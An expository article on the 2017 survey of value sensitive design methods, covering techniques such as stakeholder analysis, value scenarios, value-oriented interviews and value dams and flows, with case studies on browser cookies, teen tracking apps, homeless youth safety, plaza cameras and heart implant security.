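# The 2017 survey of value sensitive design methods

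## The survey and its fourteen methods

Value sensitive design is an approach to designing technology that takes account of human values throughout the process. Batya Friedman introduced the term in a 1996 magazine article. In 1999 she and Peter Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington. The three set up the Value Sensitive Design Lab there, according to Friedman and Hendry's *Value Sensitive Design* (2019). Researchers at the lab and elsewhere have since applied the approach to web browsers, heart implants, urban planning software and an archive of video interviews from the Rwanda genocide tribunal.

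Researchers in value sensitive design took many of their techniques directly from anthropology, psychology and other fields. Where nothing suitable existed, they adapted a technique or invented one. After twenty years, nobody had collected the results in one place. In November 2017, *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, by Friedman, Hendry and Borning of the University of Washington, collected fourteen of these techniques.

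### The basic ideas

Friedman and colleagues define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics and morality. For example, a householder probably buys a doorbell camera for security, but privacy and trust between neighbours matter too.

The householder is a direct stakeholder, meaning someone who interacts with the technology. The postal worker and the children next door are indirect stakeholders because the camera films them even though they never open the app. One person can be both, as when a householder who has her own camera is also filmed by the one across the road.

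A value tension is a conflict between values that a design has to deal with. The householder's security may conflict with the neighbour's privacy. Tensions also arise within one person, as when a father likes knowing that his daughter got home safely but dislikes keeping a log of her movements. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat most tensions as constraints on the design rather than as choices between values. A camera that films the step but masks the pavement gives the householder some security and the neighbour some privacy.

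Designers combine three kinds of investigation to find such solutions. In a conceptual investigation they analyse ideas, such as what privacy means on a doorstep that strangers can see from the street. In an empirical investigation they study people, for instance by interviewing postal workers about being filmed. In a technical investigation they examine the device, including how long it stores footage and whether it could store less. Designers go back and forth among the three, since they may learn from an interview that their first definition of privacy was too narrow.

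The methods rest on Friedman and colleagues' view that technology and society shape each other, and that neither simply determines the other. People's wish for security shapes the camera's design, and once half the street has one, the cameras change what people expect when they walk past. Several of the methods therefore direct attention to widespread and long-term use as well as to the first buyer.

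### How the authors chose, and what they chose

Friedman and colleagues used four criteria to select the methods. Each method had to have been invented or substantially adapted for studying values in technology, which ruled out standard techniques borrowed with little change. Each had to be relatively self-contained, and the set as a whole had to cover a broad range of values and applications. They also preferred methods that researchers had used and refined in several projects.

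The survey presents its list as representative, not complete. A Google Scholar search in October 2017 found more than 3,500 works containing the phrase "value sensitive design", with over 400 new ones in each of the two previous years, and the survey leaves the analysis of that wider literature to others. The fourth criterion was only a preference. The survey lists only one foundational study each for three of the fourteen methods (value source analysis, ethnographically informed inquiry and the action-reflection model). Nearly all the foundational studies come from the survey's authors, their collaborators and their former students, so the list is best read as one research group's account of its own practice.

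In the table, elicitation means getting people to express their views and values. Representation means putting values into a form, such as a story or a model, that others can examine.

| Method | Purpose | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect stakeholder analysis | Identify stakeholders and justify including them | Designers list those whom the technology may affect, users or not, and say how |
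| Value source analysis | Identify where values come from | Designers separate the project's stated values from their own and from those of stakeholders |
| Co-evolution of technology and social structure | Widen the range of possible designs | Designers work on rules, policies or laws together with the technology |
| Value scenario | Represent and elicit values | Designers or stakeholders write short stories about the technology's wider and longer-term effects |
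| Value sketch | Represent and elicit values | Participants draw how they understand a technology or a place |
| Value-oriented semi-structured interview | Elicit values | Interviewers ask whether a feature is all right, then ask why |
| Scalable information dimensions | Elicit values | Researchers repeat a question while changing the scale, such as how precise a location is |
| Value-oriented coding manual | Analyse values | Researchers sort answers, drawings or other material into defined categories |
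| Value-oriented mock-up, prototype or field deployment | Represent and elicit values | People react to, or build, an early version of the technology |
| Ethnographically informed inquiry regarding values and technology | Analyse how values, technology and social structure relate | A researcher follows a community over a long period |
| Model for informed consent online | Provide design principles and analyse values | Designers check whether users understand and freely accept what a system does |
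| Value dams and flows | Analyse values | Designers drop options that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose, then favour widely liked ones |
| Value sensitive action-reflection model | Represent and elicit values | Participants design something, then reconsider it in the light of a prompt |
| Envisioning Cards | Serve as a general toolkit for industry, research and teaching | Teams draw from 32 cards, each with a theme and a short design activity |

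Elicitation is the most common purpose, shared by six of the fourteen methods. Far fewer help with choosing between designs. Friedman and colleagues recognised this gap and named four areas that particularly needed new methods: identifying and prioritising indirect stakeholders, eliciting the emotions that go with values, imagining effects across several lifetimes, and resolving value tensions.

### Informed consent and the browser cookie

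The model for informed consent online began with the question of when a website's visitors have really agreed to be tracked through cookies. Most Internet users still face this problem. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer and reads again later. Cookies let a site remember a shopping basket, but they also let companies track people.

In the model, "informed" covers disclosure, which means telling people what the system will do and what good or harm may follow, and comprehension, which means that they understand it. "Consent" covers three more conditions. Voluntariness requires that nobody pressures or manipulates the person. Competence requires that the person can make the decision, which a young child may not be able to do. Agreement requires a clear opportunity to accept or decline. The model also includes a practical condition, that asking for consent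 must not unduly burden people.

This last condition conflicts with the others. A browser that asked about every cookie would do well on disclosure and agreement, but its users would soon be clicking without reading. Several of the model's eight design principles address this difficulty. *Model for Informed Consent Online*, a guide for design teams, presents them as practical steps, which include deciding first whether a feature needs consent at all, being careful about treating mere use as consent, letting users control the "nuisance factor", avoiding jargon, running a field test to check that people understand, and describing choices by their effects. For example, a browser could replace "Accept a persistent cookie" with "let this shop recognise you for a year", so that people know what will happen to them.

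In 2001 Millett, Friedman and Felten, in *Cookies and web browser design*, used criteria of this kind to examine five years of changes to Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, starting in 1995. They concluded that cookie handling had improved but six problems remained, and they proposed a remedy for each. One problem was the default setting. In the University of Washington's *Persistent Problems and Remedies*, a lecture slide on the work, the researchers pointed out that in mid-1999 both browsers accepted all cookies by default, as Netscape had in 1995. The controls added in those four years therefore did not help people who never changed their settings. The researchers wanted a default that preserved consent without overwhelming people with questions, and they expected sophisticated users to need a different solution from everyone else. They also conceded, in the University of Washington's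 *Some Conclusions from Our Work*, that some remedies were difficult or no longer possible because they required changes outside the browser.

Friedman, Howe and Felten (2002) then set four goals for redesigning browsers and worked in cycles, building a feature, testing it and returning to the goals and the consent criteria. Their addition to Mozilla, an open-source browser, had two main features. One kept users aware of cookies at the edge of their attention, and the other let them deal with a cookie when it mattered. The work shows that designers can use the model to find specific faults and repair them. It is weaker evidence that ordinary users end up better informed, since tests of this kind serve mainly to improve a prototype.

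The model also has uses outside the browser. In a project with a large technology company, Friedman and others combined it with a standard analysis of security threats to work out privacy terms for an open-source phone system that tracked location. Lawyers wrote the terms into the software licence, so developers who later reused the code had to respect them.

### Values in a community over time

Ethnographically informed inquiry is meant for conflicts that appear only after a group has lived with a technology for months or years, whereas a consent check suits a single decision by a single user. A researcher spends a long period with a community, observing how its members take up and adapt a technology and where it leads them to act against values they hold strongly.

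The survey's one example is a 2012 study by Lisa Nathan, who trained at the lab. She studied two ecovillages, one well established and one just getting started, where members choose to live together in an environmentally sustainable way. Members of both had to reconcile their commitment to sustainability with their use of and dependence on information technology. Nathan also found a conflict over fairness in the younger village. The community valued equal access to information, but email disadvantaged members who had little technical skill or couldn't afford good Internet access.

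A designer examining an email program would have had no reason to look for that problem, because it came from the way one community shared its news. That is a good argument for the method, but an ecovillage is a favourable case. People in one have usually said openly what they value, which makes it easier to notice when their habits depart from it. An office or a block of flats would be a harder test, because the researcher would first have to find out whether the people there shared any values.

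### From fourteen methods to seventeen

Friedman and Hendry expanded the survey into a chapter of their 2019 book and added three methods. The first was stakeholder tokens, small figures that participants label and arrange to show who has a stake in an issue and how those people relate. The tokens are not in the 2017 survey, though writers often count them among its fourteen methods, and the work by Daisy Yoo that Friedman and Hendry cite for them dates from 2018. The mistake is easy to make because much of the chapter repeats the survey word for word, and the chapter's table lists the tokens second, after stakeholder analysis.

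The other two additions concern problems that one generation is unlikely to solve, such as recovery from genocide or the regrowth of an old forest. The survey had already described "multi-lifespan design" as a theoretical idea, but included no method for it. In the multi-lifespan timeline, participants work on a sheet of paper about four metres long that covers the past century and the next. Organisers mark ten to fifteen past events on it beforehand. Each participant sticks down a strip of tape covering about 75 years to represent a lifetime, then adds social and technological events, first remembered ones and then imagined ones. In multi-lifespan co-design, participants then design something for use a generation ahead. Yoo and colleagues tried both methods with Rwandans and others from the African Great Lakes region who were living in the United States. The participants designed information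 systems that might support justice and healing twenty years later.

The three additions address two of the four needs the survey named, finding stakeholders and thinking across lifetimes. Friedman and Hendry (2026), in *Value Sensitive Design, Second Edition*, added five more methods, for a total of twenty-two. The new methods include data statements, which document the datasets behind machine learning systems, and Security Cards, for brainstorming about threats. There has been less progress on resolving value tensions. In the lab's current list, on its page *About VSD*, value dams and flows is still the only method whose stated purpose includes resolving them.

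### Combining the methods and learning to use them

Friedman and colleagues think a single method is unlikely to satisfy all the commitments of value sensitive design. They expect teams to combine methods and change them to fit the case.

Friedman and colleagues' main example of combining methods is a pair of studies about mobile phones and the safety of homeless young people. In the first, participants wrote value scenarios and marked safe and unsafe places on a map. In the second, researchers gave eleven of those scenarios to people who were building model phones, and used Envisioning Cards to make them reconsider their designs. The second study alone used four of the fourteen methods. Friedman and colleagues set no fixed order for combining methods, and a team may start from a value, a technology, a policy or a setting, whichever is most central to its work.

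The survey also states that written instructions are not enough: "No simple algorithm or checklist will suffice". It adds that an expert will probably use a method differently from a novice, and that people learn the skill by practising and reflecting on what they did. This is believable, but it makes the methods hard to judge, because when a project turns out badly, the fault may lie with the method or with the people who used it.

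It also fits poorly with the aim of reaching working engineers. In the Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026), Friedman describes engineers who protest that they are not moral philosophers and have little time. The lab therefore wanted a toolkit that engineers could use quickly and with confidence. Friedman asked for "progress, not perfection", saying that the toolkit might not lead engineers to perfect systems but would lead to better ones.

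## Identifying who is affected and imagining the effects

A team that uses value sensitive design usually starts by working out whom its technology will affect. It can easily miss people other than the intended users. In 2013, for example, researchers working on a phone app for bus passengers used stakeholder analysis to identify bus drivers as another important group.

### Stakeholder analysis

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the team first list everyone the technology might reasonably affect, including institutions and whole societies, and then correct the list by talking to people. They also suggest defining each group clearly and working through awkward cases, such as a city planner who belongs to two groups because she uses a computer simulation to compare transport plans and will also travel on whatever gets built.

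The team then lists the likely benefits and harms for each group, which help it identify the values at stake. The link can be obvious, as when an invasion of privacy points to the value of privacy, or less direct. For example, a companion robot may benefit a person's psychological welfare, but it also raises questions about accountability and about whether the robot deserves moral consideration.

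The list of stakeholders soon grows too long to act on. Friedman and colleagues advise prioritizing indirect stakeholders whom the technology affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue is involved, and large groups whom it affects somewhat. This shortens the list, but it doesn't settle how to weigh the two kinds of group against each other, for example forty people in some danger against forty thousand with a minor nuisance. The team must, however, explain why it leaves a group out as well as why it includes one, so that others can at least challenge the choice.

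Listing a group as affected doesn't guarantee that its members can speak freely. Workers on an assembly line may have little control over a new system and good reason not to criticise it in front of their managers. Friedman and colleagues want designers to make it as safe as possible for such people to take part, and to find advocates for those who cannot represent themselves.

*Methods*, a University of Washington teaching text, applies the analysis to an electronic health record that doctors, nurses and insurers can open but patients cannot. Patients are indirect stakeholders in this case, even though an error in the record could lead to the wrong treatment. If the hospital gives them access, they become direct stakeholders, while their relatives remain indirect ones. So indirect stakeholders aren't necessarily less important, and a design decision can move a person from one group to the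 other.

The text also describes two common kinds of indirect stakeholder. A bystander comes across the technology by chance, like a commuter who ends up in a street photographer's picture. A data subject is someone about whom a system collects information, like a driver whose number plate a police camera reads. Shared e-scooters affect many bystanders, since pedestrians have to walk around them. Kegalle (2026), in *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*, used e-scooter sharing in Melbourne as the case study for a version of value sensitive design that gives more weight to local conditions.

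### Value source analysis and UrbanSim

Designers' own values can enter a system without anyone deciding that they should. In value source analysis, a team separates the values the project has openly agreed to support, the designers' personal values, and the stakeholders' values. The project's values often come from a public process or from the terms of its funding.

The survey's example is UrbanSim, a large computer simulation of land use and transport that planners can use to compare policies. Its designers tended to favour protecting the environment, but the team had committed to representativeness, which meant treating environmental values even-handedly alongside others such as economic development. Friedman and colleagues report that the team therefore set up periodic design reviews to check that the system served the project's stated values.

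A simulation needs this kind of check because it can be accurate and still one-sided. If it reports ten measures of pollution and one of employment, every figure may be correct, but a council reading the results will learn mostly about pollution. Value source analysis can alert a team to that risk. Reviewers who share the designers' views may overlook the same things, so whether the reviews remove the slant depends partly on who does them.

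The health record example shows how a designer's values can also sway a dispute between stakeholders. In the exercise in *Methods*, some doctors think patients will misunderstand their records, while patients believe they have a right to read them and correct mistakes. The engineers could easily side with the doctors without meaning to, because they care about security and each additional person with access could leak the records.

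### Stakeholder tokens

Both of these analyses depend on a good list of stakeholders, and Daisy Yoo thought that most published studies announced their key stakeholders without explaining how they had found them. Her stakeholder tokens, which joined the catalogue in 2019, give designers a procedure that others can repeat. She took the idea partly from Lego Serious Play, in which adults use toy bricks to think through a problem. A session works as follows:

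1. The researchers draft a list of direct and indirect stakeholders and choose a few groups to invite. They may pick prominent groups in order to understand them in depth, or neglected ones in order to widen the picture.
2. They prepare 10 to 20 tokens. Yoo used wooden peg dolls about six centimetres tall. The tokens should be easy to tell apart but should not suggest a particular gender, race or age.
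3. Participants quickly write the names of stakeholders on stickers or tape. The researcher asks who is important, who else would care about the issue, and whether anyone is missing.
4. Participants attach the labels to the tokens, either at random or with the larger tokens standing for the more important stakeholders.
5. They place the tokens on a large sheet of paper and draw the relationships between them. The researcher may also ask them to act out a short scene with the figures.

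Yoo tried the method in the summer of 2016 in Washington State, where medical aid-in-dying had been legal since 2009. Under this practice a doctor prescribes a lethal dose of medicine that a terminally ill patient can choose to take. Of the 27 participants, 15 worked in medical institutions, for instance as doctors, nurses, chaplains and social workers. The other 12 volunteered for organisations that counsel people at the end of life.

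Each participant named between 8 and 17 stakeholders, which produced 341 labels. Yoo sorted these into 21 top-level categories, many with subcategories. "Physician", for example, covered prescribing doctors, doctors who give second opinions, and palliative care specialists. Participants also named easily overlooked groups, including morticians, medical examiners, the military, and authors and artists.

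When explaining their drawings, participants often spoke of core and peripheral stakeholders, and tended to put the core ones in the middle of the sheet. These terms describe how close someone is to the issue, whereas "direct" and "indirect" describe whether someone uses the technology. For example, a dying patient is a core stakeholder even if she never uses the hospital's software, while a clerk who uses it all day may be peripheral. Participants may have found it more natural to think about closeness because Yoo's topic did not centre on a single device.

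The study shows that people can use the tokens to produce long, detailed lists, but Yoo didn't test whether these lists are better than those produced by other methods. Twenty-seven professionals with only pen and paper might also have thought of morticians. No patients, relatives or opponents of aid-in-dying took part, although Yoo expected to study such groups later. She recruited some participants through others, which tends to bring in people who know each other. She called her findings preliminary and said that the method did not fully answer whose values should count.

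### Value scenarios

Once a team has listed the stakeholders, it still needs to imagine how a technology might affect them. In 2007, Lisa Nathan, Predrag Klasnja and Batya Friedman proposed the value scenario for this purpose. Their paper included two example stories, one about avoiding crime while navigating a city and the other about social robots.

Designers had written scenarios for years, but these usually focused on particular features and the immediate setting. Such a scenario for a doorbell camera might describe a householder who sees a courier on her phone and tells him where to leave a parcel. A value scenario would also describe what happens five years later, when every house in the street has a camera. Friedman and colleagues list six things that value scenarios emphasise: implications for direct and indirect stakeholders, key values, widespread use, indirect impacts, longer-term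 use, and systemic effects, meaning changes to the wider set of people and institutions around the technology. Writers may give some of these more space than others.

Researchers have used the method in three linked projects, which began with stories they wrote themselves and ended with stories that helped other people design something.

#### Parents who track their teenagers

*Parenting from the Pocket* (Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues, 2010) examined phone and car technology that parents could use to keep their teenagers safe. Before interviewing anyone, the researchers wrote roughly 20 value scenarios to explore what could go wrong and for whom.

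One of the stories is about PhoneTracker, an imaginary app that lets parents secretly read a teenager's messages and switch on the phone's microphone. Paul, a widower, is close to his 14-year-old son Ben. His colleague Betty boasts of using the app on her daughter and says that any parent who doesn't is negligent. Paul is appalled at first, but eventually installs it on Ben's phone. For months he finds nothing wrong and rather enjoys knowing what his son is doing. He also learns things about Ben's best friend Jon that Jon's parents probably don't know, and wonders whether to tell them. Then Ben catches him looking at the website, storms out and throws the phone away, and their relationship never quite recovers.

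An ordinary design scenario would probably have ended when Paul installed the app and felt reassured. The longer story brings in Jon, an indirect stakeholder who never agreed to any monitoring. It also suggests, through Betty, that once enough parents use such an app, others may feel they have to.

Another story describes a different design, called uSafe. Naomi, who is 15, thinks a man from her bus is following her, but nothing has happened that she could report to the police. With uSafe she could send messages and photographs to a server that keeps them for six months and releases them only under a court warrant. Naomi likes it because she decides when to use it. PhoneTracker and uSafe are both meant to keep people safe, so a team that compares the stories can see how much it matters who controls the information.

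Czeskis and colleagues then interviewed 18 people, nine teenagers and their parents. They asked participants to imagine themselves first as direct and then as indirect stakeholders. For instance, a parent might imagine using the app on her own child, and then the parent of her child's friend using it in a way that also collected information about her child.

Participants' answers differed significantly depending on whether the information was about a teenager's mood or location, whether there was an emergency, and whether the system gave notice. The researchers concluded that a system should protect a teenager's information strongly on ordinary days but reveal it at once in an emergency, which is a difficult technical requirement. The interviews support some of the concerns in the stories, particularly the one about secrecy, but they are not an independent test because the same researchers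 wrote the stories and then chose the questions.

#### Stories by homeless young people

In the second project, reported in *Improving the Safety of Homeless Young People with Mobile Phones* (2011), Woelfer, Iverson and colleagues asked 43 people in Seattle to write a story about how a phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. Nineteen of the writers were homeless young people, 11 of whom owned a phone at the time. The others were four staff members from local services, two university police officers and 18 members of the public.

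The stories could be true or invented. The researchers hoped people would be more willing to reveal something risky if they could disguise the facts, and some participants probably did so. Two young men described using a phone to avoid the police. One wrote a fairy tale in which three little pigs pass on warnings by phone about a wolf who is hunting squatters. The other told a realistic story about friends who rang to warn him of "the boys", which gave him time to hide his cannabis. In the group discussion, one participant explained the need for caution: "Letting people know where I feel safe, makes me feel less safe."

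The stories averaged 44 words. The researchers sorted them by situation, purpose, use of the phone, and whose safety was at stake, and a second coder closely agreed with the results. In about half the stories, something bad happens and the main character phones for help. The less common stories were often more useful for design. One young woman wrote that a hitchhiker who holds a phone to her ear is less likely to attract a "weirdo", even if she isn't talking to anyone. Others wanted to record harassment, including by the police. Some wrote warnings, including a young man who thought that anyone who called the police about a crime might later be beaten for "snitching".

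Woelfer and colleagues used this material to develop several feature ideas, including a panic button that a person could press without looking at the phone and a way to send recordings straight to someone who could act on them. A designer who had never lived on the street might have proposed a large, visible emergency button, which could put its user in more danger.

Most people described a phone helping, but this was to be expected because the researchers had asked how a phone could help. That limits what can be concluded from the counts. The researchers also found no statistically significant differences between the groups of writers, or between men and women, but with only two police officers and four service staff, they could have missed even large ones.

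The same study used value sketches, in which people draw what they might find hard to put into words. The young people, service staff and police officers marked safe places in green and unsafe places in red on maps of the neighbourhood, one map for daytime and one for night. The young people marked service agencies 32 times, 28 of them as safe, and marked bars as unsafe every time. The maps showed where people felt safe but little about why. In discussion, one young man said that some of the staff at the agencies were harsh and did not make him feel safe. In an earlier study of web browsers, participants drew what they understood by a "secure connection". One drew information that was protected while it travelled, and another drew a box around a safe place on the web. These different ideas could lead people to make different decisions about what to send.

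### Using the stories to question a design

Yoo and others reused 11 of the Seattle stories in their phone-design workshop, which they reported in 2013. Homeless young people, service staff and police officers made models from paper and clay. Each participant then chose one story as a prompt, considered whether the model would work in that situation, and used a sheet to record any changes or explain why none were needed.

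This procedure is called the value sensitive action-reflection model, and participants can repeat the cycle as often as they like. The prompt may come from stakeholders, as the stories did, or from designers. For example, someone who has designed a phone with a loud alarm might choose the story about snitching and decide to make the alarm silent.

The order matters because people who see the stories before they start may simply design for those situations. People who already have a model can compare it with a case they hadn't considered. They can also leave the model alone, and are asked to explain why on the sheet. A researcher can use these sheets to find out which stories led to changes, but would need to test a working phone to learn whether the changes made anyone safer.

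The workshop used some of the 32 Envisioning Cards as the designers' prompts. Each card has a title and a picture on one side and the theme and activity on the other. The cards fall under four headings: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (what happens when a technology becomes widespread). Their titles include "Changing Hands", "Reappropriation" and "Political Realities". The headings closely match the elements of a value scenario. Nathan and Friedman worked on both the cards and value scenarios, according to Value Sensitive Design's *All publications, sorted by year*.

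The cards are quicker to use than value scenarios because a team can draw one in a meeting without writing or collecting anything first. Teams have used them to look for problems in cloud computing. At a professional workshop, they were also used to discuss persuasion profiling, in which a system learns which kinds of argument work on each person. However, a card can only contain a general question, such as who else a product might affect, while the homeless young people's stories included details that a team would be unlikely to think of.

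### What stories can and cannot show

A value scenario can show that an effect is possible and why someone would care about it, but not how likely it is. The story of Paul and Ben gives parents a reason to worry about secret tracking, but it doesn't show how many families would quarrel over it. Writing more stories wouldn't help, because if 15 out of 20 ended badly, that would only reflect the people who wrote them. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to compare families who use a tracking app with similar families who don't.

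Good writing can make this problem worse. Each added detail about Paul's job, his late wife and his canoe trips with Ben makes the story more convincing but that exact sequence of events less probable. A team might therefore spend its time on a vivid danger and neglect a duller but much more common one.

The same limit applies to scenario methods in general. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) say in *Scenarios in Computing Research* that scenarios help people think about uncertainty but do not predict the future. They reviewed 59 papers published between January 2015 and January 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. Interest has grown quickly, with an average of two papers a year up to 2020 and 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59 papers.

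The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn about stakeholders' needs and values. Another 12 papers aimed to help marginalised groups imagine the technology they wanted, 10 to encourage ethical reflection, 10 to anticipate threats, and 5 to explore how people might react to something new. The PhoneTracker and homelessness projects would fit into these categories, but the review is only indirect evidence about value scenarios because its search terms did not include "value scenario".

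Barnett and colleagues also recorded how much influence participants had. In 21 papers the researchers only consulted people, for example by asking them to rate scenarios, and in 19 of those, experts had written all the scenarios. In 13 papers participants could change what the researchers had prepared, and in 22 they helped to create the scenarios or shared control of the work. The remaining three involved no participants. This matters when stories are used to discover overlooked concerns, because people who only rate a finished story have little chance to raise a problem its author didn't think of.

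## Asking for judgements and choosing among designs

An interview gives people more chance to raise an unexpected problem than a finished story does, because the interviewer can follow up on whatever they mention. In a value-oriented semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares questions but can depart from them. A typical opening question is whether it is "all right or not all right" for a technology to have a certain feature. The researcher then asks "why?" and may repeat the question.

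### Asking why, and asking again

Friedman and colleagues illustrate this in their survey with an older person who dislikes a video monitoring system at home. When the interviewer asks why, the person explains that the family may know that visitors come, so that they don't worry, but not who the visitors are. When the interviewer asks why again, the person answers that one of them might be a new friend, and that this is not the family's business.

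The first answer reveals a value tension, since the person wants the family to feel reassured but also wants to withhold something from them. The second shows that the person objects because of privacy rather than, say, the look of the camera. A designer might abandon the system after hearing only "not all right", but with both answers could try a version that reports a visit without showing the visitor.

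The interviewer can also describe two opposing views and ask which is closer to the participant's own. For example, the interviewer might say that some people want the family to see everything because help would come sooner, while others want an alert only after a fall. The participant can reject either view without contradicting the interviewer, because both are attributed to other people.

Friedman and colleagues advise researchers to ask about concrete situations as well as directly about a value. A question such as "What is privacy?" lets people define the problem in their own terms, but they have many ideas they cannot easily describe in the abstract. Someone who struggles to define privacy may know at once whether a daughter should see who came to tea. Researchers still need to work out beforehand what privacy involves to know which situations to ask about.

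### Cameras in a public plaza

Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) used both kinds of question in *The Watcher and the Watched*. They mounted a camera on a university building above a plaza and showed the live picture on a 50-inch screen that covered an office window. One aim was to test whether a screen could give office workers some of the benefits of a real window. The workers were direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza, whose faces were recognisable on the screen, were indirect ones.

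The researchers surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 120 people. In the survey, 22% said the display violated their privacy. When the researchers offered two opposing views, 23% chose the view that the display was troubling.

The researchers then used scalable information dimensions, a method of repeating a question while changing the amount or degree of something. Munson and colleagues (2011), for instance, asked how comfortable people would be if others could search public records by state, by city, and so on down to a home address. In the plaza study, the researchers varied where the picture appeared and how many people could see it.

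| Where the live picture appears | Said "not all right" |
|---|---|
| Office in the building, with a window | 24% |
| Office in the building, without a window | 28% |
| One apartment half a mile away | 47% |
| One apartment in Tokyo | 46% |
| Thousands of local homes | 42% |
| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 44% |
| Millions of homes around the world | 43% |

Comparing rows that differ in only one respect shows what mattered to people. Objections rose sharply once the picture was shown outside the building, but they did not rise with the size of the audience, as a designer might assume. Among the 39% of respondents whose answers varied, 80% objected to showing it in one nearby apartment and only 66% to showing it in thousands of local homes. The interviews suggested that this was because more viewers meant more people who could help in an emergency. One participant also found a lone watcher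 nearby creepier than one in Tokyo, who couldn't come to the campus.

Altogether, 55% of respondents objected to at least one situation, while 22% saw a violation of privacy. Most of this gap arises because the situations went well beyond the real installation. In the two office situations, which were closest to it, 24% and 28% objected. The concrete questions therefore mainly showed where people's tolerance ended, rather than concerns that a question about privacy misses.

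Answers may also depend on whether people compare situations. The researchers told one group of 250 survey respondents that the camera was recording, another that it was not, and a third nothing. The share who saw a violation was 28% in the first group, 22% in the second and 20% in the third, and the groups' other answers did not differ significantly. The interviewers asked each person about a live picture first and then about recording. Between 53% and 93% objected to recording, depending on their sex and where they were. People probably notice a change more when they have just considered the alternative, so the interview method may exaggerate their reaction to a system they met on its own.

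The researchers acknowledged that their questions drew attention to privacy and that the results might therefore overstate people's concern. The participants were also young, with 90% of interviewees between 18 and 25.

### Sorting the reasons

The interviews filled about 1,160 pages of transcript. To analyse them, the team wrote a value-oriented coding manual, a set of categories with definitions and sample responses. *Coding Manual for "The Watcher and The Watched"*, by Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2005), has ten main categories of reasons, most with subcategories. One is "informed consent". Another, "personal interest", covers likes and dislikes, such as "I personally like watching people".

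The manual also has rules for answers that are hard to code. If someone gives two independent reasons, the coder records both. If someone says the display is all right "because you're not recording it", the coder records no reason, since the interviewer had already stated that condition.

The researchers developed the categories from half of the interviews and then used them to code every interview. A second person recoded 24 interviews. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.92 for judgements and 0.82 for reasons. Two trained people could therefore apply the rules similarly, though that doesn't prove the categories are right. The researchers said their theoretical commitments helped determine the coding when an answer had several legitimate readings.

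People who objected to the display appealed most often to informed consent, which they mentioned in 38% of cases on average. In the survey, 36% of those who saw a violation of privacy said that it would remain one even with a large sign, so a sign would not fully solve the problem.

### Mock-ups of security for heart implants

The plaza interviews also showed that people may react differently to a technology once it is in front of them. Of the 15 men watching the screen, no more than one objected to any of the seven situations. Men in the same office who only imagined the screen objected significantly more often and answered similarly to men in the plaza. Women's answers did not differ significantly across these groups.

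A value-oriented mock-up or prototype, which can be a rough model, a video or a working system, gives people something to see or handle before the real technology exists. In *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), Denning, Borning and colleagues used rough models to study security for heart implants. Two years earlier, researchers including some of the same team had shown that someone with cheap, home-made equipment could change the settings of one defibrillator by radio or make it deliver a large shock. A password could prevent this, but it could also endanger the patient by locking out a doctor who needed to switch the device off before an emergency operation.

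The study reports on 13 patients at a Boston clinic, whose average age was 68. The researchers showed them eight designs:

- a medical alert bracelet with a password engraved on it
- a tattoo of a password as a barcode, in ordinary ink
- the same tattoo in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light
- a wristband that blocks unauthorised equipment while the patient wears it and allows any equipment to connect once someone removes it
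- a similar wristband that also warns of strong magnets and calls the emergency services
- a similar wristband with an extra function of the patient's choice, such as a watch
- an implant that opens itself to all medical equipment when it detects an emergency
- a device that medical staff hold against the patient's body to gain access

The models helped patients picture the designs and keep track of them. They also distracted some patients, who judged the particular object instead of the idea. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making two different-looking sets of wristbands.

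Computer security specialists had often suggested tattoos to the researchers, since a patient cannot lose one. A Jewish patient said that a tattoo on the arm meant a concentration camp. The researchers had expected such a reaction, and the mock-up confirmed it. Patients also complained about wristbands that would catch on things or need charging, and one did not want to wear a sign "that there's something wrong with me".

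### Value dams and flows

Once people have given their judgements, a team still has to choose a design. Value dams and flows is a procedure for doing so:

1. The team lists the options and asks stakeholders which they strongly object to and which they like.
2. It drops any option that draws strong objections from more than a small percentage of people. These options are the dams. Friedman and colleagues report in the survey that researchers have used a threshold of roughly 7 to 10%, and they call the right figure an open research question.
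3. Among the remaining options, it favours those that "a good percentage" of people like. These are the flows. The survey gives no figure for this step.

The procedure gives a few strong objections more weight than widespread approval. That makes sense when a design would seriously harm those who object, while the others would lose only a small convenience without it. The University of Washington's *Glossary* also mentions other ways to deal with a value tension: cost-benefit analysis, designs that remove the conflict, and discussions in which people accept that the conflict will remain.

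In an invented example, a company asks 100 employees about four designs for an internal message board and counts a design as a flow if at least 50 of them like it.

| Option | Strongly object | Like | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 70 | Dropped |
| B | 8 | 60 | Dropped with a 7% threshold, favoured with a 10% one |
| C | 4 | 55 | Favoured |
| D | 1 | 15 | Kept but not favoured |

The company drops A even though it is the most popular. With a 10% threshold, B remains, and the company might well choose it because more people like it than C. With a 7% threshold, C is the only favoured option. The outcome can therefore depend on a small difference between two thresholds, neither of which has much evidence to support it.

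Now suppose that the four people who object to C are the company's only blind employees, and that C doesn't work with their screen readers. They make up 4% of the respondents but 100% of their group, so if the company counts each group separately, it must drop or repair C. If it had surveyed 1,000 people and found no further objectors, the share would have fallen to 0.4%, but C would still harm those four people just as much. Counting by group also has a problem, because one person in a group of four is 25% of it and could veto anything. With so few people, the company would do better to look at their reasons.

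The heart-implant study had this problem with small numbers. Only 11 patients gave usable answers to the comparison, so each counted for 9%. Nobody disliked the hand-held device, but between two and six patients disliked each of the other designs. If the researchers had treated each dislike as a strong objection and applied the usual threshold, only the hand-held device would have remained, even though only three patients liked it.

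Denning and colleagues therefore extended the method to look for a set of designs that would suit most patients. The set included the hand-held device, the wristband with emergency features, and the ultraviolet tattoo. Five patients liked the wristband, more than liked any other design. Only two liked the tattoo, but those two liked neither of the other designs. With all three available, nine of the 11 patients had at least one option they liked. A team can keep a disliked design if the people who dislike it can choose another, which they could not do with a shared message board.

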